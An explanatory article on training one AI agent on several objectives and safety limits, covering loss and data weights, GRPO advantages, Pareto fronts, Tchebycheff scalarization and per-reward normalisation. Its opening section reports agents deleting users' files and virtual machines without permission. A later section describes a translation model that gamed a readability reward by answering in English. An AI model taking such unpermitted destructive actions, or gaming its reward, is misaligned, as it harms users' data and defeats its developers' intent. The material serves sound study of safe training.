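# Training One AI Agent on Many Tasks and Safety Limits: Weighting the Objectives, and Joint versus Sequential Fine-Tuning

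## What does it mean to train one model on several objectives at once?

Multi-objective training means adjusting one AI model so that it gets better at several things together. Each of these is an objective, which the developer must express as a number, either a loss to lower or a reward to raise. The model has only one set of parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, so a change made for one objective affects all the others. Researchers call the effect transfer when the others improve and interference when they get worse.

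The idea is older than language models. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Rich Caruana trained small neural networks on several related tasks through a shared inner layer, and argued that the extra tasks helped the network generalise on the main one. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. It used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato passed half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks, but was still weaker than a specialist on some. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while an agent that the team trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. Reed and colleagues thought that a larger network or a different training method might close the gap, so the result is not clear evidence that training on many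 tasks makes a model worse at each one.

Language models have since taken over Gato's role. The word "agent" now means a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's Dots in an appendix. Dots are always-on agents for general use, powered by one model.

A smaller example makes the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose an office agent must fix code, book travel, follow formatting instructions (say, "answer in a table") and never delete files without permission. The last requirement addresses a real problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases while running with full access to their machines. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts an internal case in which a user approved the removal of three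 named virtual machines; the agent could not find them, so it picked three others and deleted those without asking. The problem is not limited to one company's models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

### Loss, gradient steps and imitation

A loss measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants, over a batch of examples. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

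θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has already learned to predict text from a huge corpus and train it further on example answers. The loss for each token (a word or piece of a word) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. For the office agent, an example might be a transcript in which an assistant asks before emptying a folder. Developers leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

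### Reinforcement learning and the group comparison

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. A program or another model scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write SFT and RL as one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in RL it depends on how well the rollout went and can be negative.

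A common way to set that coefficient is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several rollouts for the same prompt, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

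Suppose the office agent has to repair a billing script and makes four rollouts. A and B pass the tests, while C and D fail, but B passes only after deleting a folder the agent had no permission to touch. The table gives the rewards and advantages under three scoring rules. A pass earns 1 under all three, and only the penalty for the deletion varies.

| Rollout | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, penalty 0.5 | Advantage | Reward, penalty 1 | Advantage |
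|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: passes, deletes folder | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

With no penalty, training reinforces B exactly as much as A. The middle rule penalises the deletion, but B's advantage is still positive because B did better than the group's average, so training would keep making that route more likely. Only a larger penalty makes B's advantage negative, and even a penalty of 1 gives B the same score as rollouts that merely failed.

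The denominator is smaller when nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, which makes the resulting values larger. A lone success among four rollouts gets +1.73, while a success in an evenly split group gets +1.00. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with lopsided results, and notes that one variant of GRPO drops the division for that reason. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the update.

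Reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for good work, and a model that training pushes hard towards it can end up with high scores and bad answers. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is typically a frozen copy of the model as it was before RL. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference, measured on text the current model produces. It is zero when the two models agree. If the ratio is typically about four, the divergence is about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.14. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Some recent work omits the KL term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use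 tools for mathematics.

The KL penalty is also an objective, with β as its weight. So even single-task RL with this penalty balances two objectives: earning task reward and staying close to the reference model.

### Three places where objectives meet

A developer can combine objectives in the loss, in the reward or in the data.

In the loss, the developer multiplies each objective by a number, its loss weight, and adds the results:

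L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Papers call this weighted sum linear scalarization. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that constant weights add no overhead to training and are easy to interpret as the importance of each task. Each set of weights specifies a different compromise between the objectives. The best achievable compromises, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, make up the Pareto front.

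When objectives are combined in the reward, their scores are added together for each rollout. The penalty in the billing example worked this way, and the developer could add another 0.2 for correct formatting. GRPO then compares only the totals, so the advantage doesn't show how much each objective contributed. The same objective can often go in either the reward or the loss. Earlier methods subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss to avoid complicating the advantages.

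The third place is the least obvious, because no weight appears in any formula. Suppose a batch of 100 SFT examples contains 60 on code, 25 on travel, 10 on formatting and 5 on file safety. The average loss over the batch is then, in expectation,

0.60 L(code) + 0.25 L(travel) + 0.10 L(formatting) + 0.05 L(file safety)

This is a weighted sum, and the weights are the shares of the data. *PiKE* (2025), a paper on choosing data mixes, equates a task's mixing weight with its number of examples divided by the batch size. A developer who has never set a loss weight has therefore still chosen weights, possibly by accident. *MedVision* (2025), a paper on medical images, used a training set with 110,000 examples of a detection task and 5,500 of each of two measurement tasks. Sampling in proportion to size would have devoted about 91% of draws to detection, so *MedVision* raised each task's count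 to the power 1/T before computing the shares. With T = 2, for instance, detection would fall to about 69%. Reed and colleagues made a similar correction by hand for Gato. One set of simulated 3D environments supplied 194 billion tokens and the main Atari set 1.26 billion, yet each got a little over 9% of the training batches.

Unlike a loss weight, a data share also changes how much of each kind of data the model trains on. The office agent's developer could instead put 25 examples of each kind in the batch and use loss weights of 2.4, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected gradient would stay the same, but the file-safety part of it would be estimated from 25 examples instead of 5, which cuts the variance of that estimate to a fifth. Over the whole run, the model would also train on five times as many file-safety examples.

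Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed mix of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and changed only the loss weights. Doubling the weight on mathematics relative to knowledge raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not fall to pay for this; it went from 31.40 to 32.27. This was pretraining of a small model, so the numbers may not carry over to fine-tuning a large agent. The result does show that getting the data mix right and getting the weights right are separate problems. (The exact match between shares and weights in the expected step also holds only for plain gradient descent. The optimizers that developers actually use transform the gradient first,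 which makes it approximate.)

### Objectives and constraints

For three of the office agent's requirements, better performance is always preferable, but a developer can trade one against another. For example, a developer might accept slightly worse formatting if the model fixes 80% of bugs instead of 70%. The rule about files is a constraint, which is a limit the model must meet, such as no more than one unpermitted deletion in 10,000 rollouts. A model that breaks the limit is unacceptable however well it books flights. Once the model is within the limit, the developer doesn't need to give up task performance to lower the deletion rate further.

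The same models can rank differently under the two readings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which agents must finish hard tasks without overwriting a user's changes, in environments that OpenAI set up to provoke the mistake. On avoiding overwrites alone, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. When the score also required finishing the task correctly, both got 0.44. The models therefore tie on the combined measure, but only GPT-5.5 would meet a minimum score of 0.85 for avoiding overwrites.

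Developers often train a limit into a model as one more reward. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wanted to stop its coding models undoing users' work, so it had a simulated user make conflicting edits during RL and gave the model positive reinforcement when it left them in place. But a reward can be outweighed, as the 0.5 penalty was in the billing example. Training can also work on the limit directly, for instance with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while it meets it. Stricter barriers sit outside the model. By default, for example, Codex runs in a sandbox that confines its file edits to the current workspace. The GPT-5.6 deletions that The Decoder reported happened with that protection off.

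### Three routes to one model

Joint training, which was used for Gato, trains a model on all the objectives in one run. Each batch contains examples of coding, travel, formatting and file safety. The developer has to choose each objective's weight or share of the batch before training starts, or adjust it during training.

Sequential training works on the objectives, or groups of them, one after another, and each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Much of the weighting then becomes a choice of the order and length of the stages. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, where a later stage erases an ability learned in an earlier one. For example, the office agent might learn to ask before deleting and then lose the habit during a long stage of training on code. Lambert's example of a fully documented staged recipe is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers used about a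 million SFT examples, then about a million pairs of better and worse answers, then RL on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable results.

The remaining option is to train separate copies of the model, called specialists, that each concentrate on one group of objectives, and then combine them. A developer can combine them by arithmetic on their parameters (weight merging) or by distillation, in which one student model learns to match the specialists' outputs. Conflicts between objectives then appear mainly when the specialists are combined. Lambert traces the current form of the distillation method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and counts nine specialists used for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

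Most real recipes combine these approaches. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through four training stages in sequence, but the last stage was joint, mixing RL on reasoning problems with RL on general preferences. The specialist recipes usually begin with a round of SFT that all the specialists share.

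## What can a weighted sum of objectives achieve, and what can it not?

Whether developers use joint training, staged training or specialists, they still have to decide how much each objective counts, and they usually do this with a weighted sum. Two objectives are enough to show what a weighted sum can and can't do.

Take the office agent, and give every candidate version of it two scores between 0 and 1. The task score is the share of jobs it finishes correctly. The safety score is the share of rollouts in which it takes no unpermitted action. RL researchers call each version a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on both objectives and strictly higher on at least one. In these terms, the Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. With a weight w between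 0 and 1 on safety, the weighted sum is

S = (1 − w) × task + w × safety

and training looks for the policy with the highest S. With more objectives, the sum has one weighted term for each.

If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. So if training finds that policy, no other policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. It is less obvious whether every policy on the front has the highest sum for some choice of weights.

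### A weight is an exchange rate

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the total. In its example of a mine that produces several minerals, the weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the value of the mine's total output. Safe behaviour has no market price, so the developer sets its relative value by choosing w.

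Suppose the front is a smooth curve and training has found the best point on it. A tiny move along the curve then leaves S unchanged, which means that (1 − w)Δtask + wΔsafety = 0. Rearranged, this is

task success given up ÷ safety gained = w ÷ (1 − w)

At w = 0.5 the developer is willing to give up one percentage point of task success for one point of safety. At w = 0.75 the rate is three points for one. The weight fixes only this price, and the shape of the front determines how much safety the developer gets for it. If safety is cheap, w = 0.5 might produce an agent that scores 0.99 on safety, and if it is expensive the same weight might produce one that scores 0.60. (The rate also depends on the units of each score, so rescaling an objective changes what its weight means.)

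### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose the developer can choose between three policies, A, B and C (unrelated to the rollouts in the billing example). The table gives their scores and their weighted sums at three values of w.

| Policy | Task | Safety | S at w = 0.4 | S at w = 0.533 | S at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.712 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
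| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.770 |

All three are on the front, since each step towards safety lowers task success. But B never has the highest sum, because it beats A only when w is above 0.579 and beats C only when w is below 0.486. As w rises, the choice switches directly from A to C at w = 0.533.

Moving from A to B loses 22 points of task success and gains 16 points of safety, or 1.38 points lost per point gained. Moving from B to C loses 18 points and gains 19, or 0.95 lost per point gained. Any fixed weighting that values safety enough to justify the first move also justifies the second, so none selects B. B lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to C.

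A developer could still have good reasons to want B. If the agent is useless below a task score of 0.65 and unacceptable below a safety score of 0.75, B is the only one of the three that meets both requirements. But a weighted sum cannot express minimum scores like these.

### Filling the dent by mixing policies

The developer could also choose between A and C at random for each rollout, running A 45% of the time and C 55%. The average task score is then 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.68, and the average safety score is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.79. This mixture matches B's task score and scores three points higher on safety, so B is no longer on the front once mixtures are available.

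Yet the draw selects A, the less safe agent, nearly half the time. Whether that matters depends on how often the developer draws. If the developer draws again for each rollout, every customer sees about 21 unsafe rollouts in 100, an improvement on the 24 under B. If the developer draws only once per customer, 45% of customers get A, which takes an unpermitted action in 40 rollouts out of 100. In some settings any draw may be inappropriate, and the 2014 survey gives the example of flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment.

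Random mixing matters for weighted sums because it removes dents in the set of achievable scores. It makes every point on the straight line between any two achievable scores achievable too, and a set with this property is called convex. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that for random policies the achievable scores form a convex shape with flat sides, and that weighted sums with positive weights then find every policy on the front. For deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, they constructed a case where weighted sums miss part of the front.

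A language model normally samples its words, so it is a random policy. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, prove that weighted sums reach the whole front in RL with a KL penalty. This problem is non-convex in terms of the policy, but becomes convex when rewritten in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights miss parts of the front in language-model RL because the scores depend on the parameters in a highly non-linear, non-convex way, but such non-convexity is not enough to show this. The proof in *SURF* assumes that the agent can adopt any policy, while a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, might be unable to learn the mixture that would fill a given dent. So it remains unclear how often real language models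 have dents in their fronts.

Even when the front has no dents, choosing a weight may not determine which policy you get. At w = 0.533, A and C tie, and so does every mixture of them. At any other weight, one of the two pure policies scores highest. A developer who wants the 45/55 mixture therefore can't specify it by choosing w. Qiu and colleagues count this as a lack of control, since the sum can reach the mixture but can't single it out. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves more generally that for almost every weight, all the best solutions have the same scores. It gives a straight front as an example where one exceptional weight makes every point optimal.

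### Equal steps in the weight, unequal steps along the front

A KL penalty breaks the tie. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, to behave like A or like C, and the reference model is equally likely to do either. Jiang and colleagues give an exact solution for single-choice problems of this kind, and here it becomes

probability of C ÷ probability of A = exp((S of C − S of A) ÷ β)

As w rises, the policy now shifts from A to C gradually but unevenly. With β = 0.1, raising w from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.7 points of safety, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 6.5. A developer who trains five agents at evenly spaced weights will get some that are nearly identical and others that are far apart.

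SURF corrects the spacing by choosing weights based on length along the front. Φ(w) is the fraction of the front's total length between the policy at weight 0 and the policy at weight w. To get N + 1 evenly spaced policies, SURF picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The table applies this rule to the A-or-C choice, with length measured only on the task and safety scores.

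| Agent | Even weights | Safety | Corrected weights | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.637 | 0.39 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.753 | 0.53 | 0.773 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.892 | 0.67 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.940 | 1 | 0.940 |

Φ is usually unknown in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains a policy at each for a while. It then measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores, fits a smooth curve to the running total of those distances, and uses it to pick better weights. SURF then resumes training from the existing policies and repeats the cycle.

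Jiang and colleagues tested this on a language model of 0.5 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the source. With the same training budget for each policy, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the smallest under even weights and 2.9 times under SURF. The 2.9 figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.4, but a less variable measure of unevenness also fell, from 0.65 to 0.30. SURF is useful for a developer who wants several agents to choose from. It only changes which weights the developer tries, so with a plain weighted sum it can't reach a policy in a dent.

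### Improving the worst shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarization replaces the sum with a maximum. The developer first finds the ideal point, which is the best achievable score on each objective taken separately. In the example it is 0.90 for task success (from A) and 0.95 for safety (from C), and no single policy reaches both. Training then minimises the worst weighted shortfall from that point:

T = max{(1 − w)(0.90 − task), w(0.95 − safety)}

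At w = 0.5, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Weighted task shortfall | Weighted safety shortfall | T (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

B has the smallest T, and it remains the best choice for every w between 0.386 and 0.678. The formula selects A below that range and C above it. Qiu and colleagues proved that for each policy on the front, some set of weights selects it, whether or not the front has dents. The formula can also select policies that are only weakly optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on every objective, but one may do better on one objective and no worse on the others. The 2014 survey uses a version that adds a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls, which breaks such ties.

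If mixtures of A and C are available, the formula no longer selects B. At w = 0.5 it selects a mixture with 53% A, which scores 0.71 on task success and 0.76 on safety and so dominates B. But the formula does give the control that the weighted sum lacks, because at w = 0.583 it selects only the 45/55 mixture.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), a paper on path planning, bounds the loss from using a weighted sum. With n objectives, the worst weighted cost of the option the sum selects is at most n times the lowest possible. In the example at w = 0.5, the sum selects A, whose worst shortfall of 0.175 is 1.6 times B's, within the limit of 2.

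The maximum also causes problems in RL because it does not add up over time. The survey gives the example of an agent that earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next. If the ideal point is (3, 3), the total has no shortfall, but each step scored separately falls short on one objective. Standard RL methods rely on adding up the scores of the steps. A similar problem arises across rollouts, where penalising the worst shortfall in each rollout is different from penalising the worst shortfall in the averages, and only the averages match the scores in the table.

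The gradient is also less steady, because it comes entirely from whichever objective is currently worst and can switch abruptly. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed versions of the formula often make deep RL unstable. A common remedy is smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which replaces the maximum with

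μ × log(Σ exp(weighted shortfall ÷ μ))

where μ controls the amount of smoothing. For B at w = 0.5, the plain maximum puts the whole gradient on task success. With μ = 0.05, 57% of the emphasis goes to task success and 43% to safety. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems for RL, found this version the most robust of the formulas it tried on fronts with deep dents. The ideal point was unknown there, so the agent had to use a running estimate.

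None of this helps if the objectives don't conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff formula to evolve harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. On a secure coding benchmark, the front held only two harnesses in the early generations. By the last generation, one harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would select it.

The geometric argument also holds only if training reaches the best policy for the chosen weights, which it may not. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a weighted sum, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak under one RL algorithm but held up under GRPO. The compromise between objectives therefore depended on the algorithm as well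 as the weights.

Lu and Jiang also worked out that a small training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the total score across the model's own rollouts, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. If the office agent tends to score highest when it skips asking for permission, the next update makes it less safe, even if another policy would be better on both objectives. The rule covers only one step at a time, and it failed to predict some of the declines in their experiments.

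### Is a single reward enough?

The limits of adding objectives together are also part of a wider dispute about RL. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied that reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective.

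Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar can represent several objectives through a weighted combination. Vamplew and colleagues reply that no linear weighting favours solutions in a dent, which is where B lies. This objection holds for weighted sums but not for all single numbers, since minimising the worst weighted shortfall, which is also a single number, selects B. Silver and colleagues also point out that a designer can in principle write a reward to induce any given behaviour, but that is little help to a developer who doesn't yet know that B exists.

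Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can express a strict priority, such as "safety first, with task success only to break ties". This is true when scores vary continuously, but with a finite list of policies, a large enough weight has the same effect. In the example, any w above 0.533 selects C, the safety-first choice.

Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising cumulative reward, so a solution to the general problem would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues treat scalar reward as the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry and turning a vector into a scalar loses information. They are right about the mathematics, but an agent with a vector of rewards still has to choose one action, so it needs some rule for ranking the outcomes. In practice, the disagreement is about whether to combine the objectives before or after learning.

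The timing of the weighting matters most when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose reward mixes travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel prices rise, a car trained on the mixture needs retraining, while one that learned about each part separately can switch policy at once. This seems to be their strongest practical argument, although the second car needs extra training beforehand to learn policies for several sets of priorities.

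Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for language to develop, though not for the full complexity of human language. They also accept that an agent maximising one external reward might build its own internal objectives, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. They think it is more practical to design the separate objectives directly, but say this does not count against the hypothesis that scalar reward can produce intelligence.

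Vamplew and colleagues' last objection is about safety. To show how much ability an agent might need to maximise a simple reward, Silver and colleagues imagine one that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects, and that might end up inventing technologies or founding a company to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, it would not be enough to make that intelligence safe. *Reward is enough* doesn't claim that it would, so the two papers hardly contradict each other on this point. Separate scores would let people see which objective an agent had sacrificed. They would also let the agent hand a decision back when it was unsure which trade-off people wanted, though someone would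 still have to choose between A, B and C.

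## Why does the same weight mean different things for different objectives?

A weight sets an exchange rate between objectives' scores when comparing finished models, but training changes a model in thousands of small steps. How far each step moves the model towards an objective depends on the weight and on several other quantities that the developer may never have checked. Two objectives that both have a weight of 1 can therefore get very different amounts of training.

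### Reward scale

The simplest of these quantities is the unit of the reward. In basic RL, the size of an update is proportional to the reward, so a task with rewards in the thousands changes the parameters more than a task with rewards around one. This is obvious in Atari games, because each has its own scoring system. Developers used to clip every reward to a small fixed range. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that clipping changes the goal, since the agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Clipping also leaves some imbalance, because some games give rewards more often than others.

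PopArt normalises each game separately. For game i, it keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the return G, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, and trains on

(G − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

The statistics μᵢ and σᵢ change as the agent improves, which would keep shifting the targets of the network that predicts returns. PopArt therefore rescales that network's last layer whenever the statistics change, so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

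On 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, PopArt raised a single agent's median score from 59.7% of human level to 110.7%. With the original rewards, the median rose from 0.3% to 107.0%, so without normalisation the agent had learned almost nothing on at least half of the games. The games differed widely in scale, with the running mean passing 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never going above 15 in Bowling. Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent with separate predictions for each game but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

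GRPO has a similar safeguard. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward for a prompt by 100 leaves the advantages unchanged. But this corrects only the scale of the total, and the individual rewards within it keep their own units. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards, one of them on a much larger scale. That reward supplies 91% of the sum GRPO uses for its denominator, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two. Its variation therefore largely determines how strongly the model learns from that prompt.

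### Spread within a group

Putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts. If all the office agent's rollouts are correctly formatted, the formatting reward has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version for large groups. When the rewards are uncorrelated,

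correlation of reward i with the advantage = σᵢ ÷ σ(total)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i across rollouts. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A developer could multiply the first reward by 5 to compensate, but the spreads differ between prompts and change during training.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words, then stopped using Japanese altogether. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate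 judge model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

To fix this, they normalised each reward within the group before adding the results. The same judge then preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, then normalises again over the whole batch to stop the advantages growing with the number of rewards.

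Liu and colleagues argue for it with a very small case. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two rollouts per prompt. On one prompt the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. GRPO calculates:

- for (0, 1), a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, 1);
- for (0, 2), a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are again (−1, 1).

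A rollout that satisfies both objectives therefore gets no more reinforcement than a rollout that satisfies only one. (Liu and colleagues report ±0.7071 rather than ±1 because they use the sample standard deviation.) If each reward is normalised separately, the first prompt still gives (−1, 1), because the other reward doesn't vary. On the second prompt, each reward gives (−1, 1), so the sum is (−2, 2).

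The method doesn't recover every lost distinction. Suppose three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each total is 1. These rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights their normalised values cancel and the advantages are still zero. Liu and colleagues say the method also helps in this case, but it does so only if the weights differ.

Normalising each objective separately can also give too much influence to one that the model has nearly mastered. Suppose the office agent makes four rollouts, and finishing the task and formatting have equal weights.

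| Rollout | Task | Format | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finishes, wrong format | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| B: finishes, right format | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| C: fails, right format | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D: fails, right format | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

GRPO gives A the same advantage as C and D. Separate normalisation ranks A below them, because a formatting mistake is rare in this group, so it counts for more than a failed task. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each objective's weight by the share of its reward still to be gained. If these four rollouts were the whole batch, the multipliers would be 0.5 for the task and 0.25 for formatting, and A's advantage would become slightly positive (+0.07). In the paper's mathematics experiments, the method beat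 GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

A small spread in rewards also limits how accurately GRPO can estimate a prompt's gradient. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for this estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum if nothing else changes. Separate normalisation divides every reward by its own standard deviation, including rewards whose small differences are mostly noise.

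### How well does separate normalisation work?

Liu and colleagues report that GDPO improved on GRPO in tool use, mathematics and code. In the tool-use test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software functions, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so normalising them separately also gave format more weight, which may account for some of the improvement.

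Another result counts against the explanation based on (0, 1) and (0, 2). Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives those two cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, yet a model trained that way produced no correctly formatted answers. Liu and colleagues reply that with more rollouts or rewards, dropping the division preserves far fewer distinctions than GDPO does.

In mathematics, the model had to answer correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters originally scored 29.8% and went over the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8% but accuracy fell to 23.1%, while GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. For larger models the results were more mixed, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues used three rewards to train a model to write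 code, GDPO achieved pass rates close to GRPO's and produced fewer bugs.

Other teams have had less success with GDPO. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a length limit. GDPO kept 97.8% of answers within the limit, but average accuracy was 13.4%, compared with 39.0% for a plain sum of rewards and 25.8% before training. Separate normalisation without GDPO's extra batch step reached 38.8%, so separate normalisation alone can't explain GDPO's low accuracy. This result conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that the batch step made training more stable.

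Hu and colleagues also tested GDPO on code. Its average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. Their own method beat both at every size. *CorrGRPO* adds up the raw rewards as GRPO does and changes only the denominator, using correlations between the rewards so that those with large units no longer dominate. *DVAO* multiplies each normalised reward by its own spread, which cancels the normalisation and in effect restores the plain sum. Both methods therefore did well while keeping the rewards' relative influence the same as in the plain sum. Equalising that influence seems most justified when the rewards have unrelated units, and less so when the developer has already put them on sensible scales.

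### Gradient size

Two tasks with identical advantages can still move the parameters by different amounts, because the gradient that the advantage multiplies may be much larger for one task.

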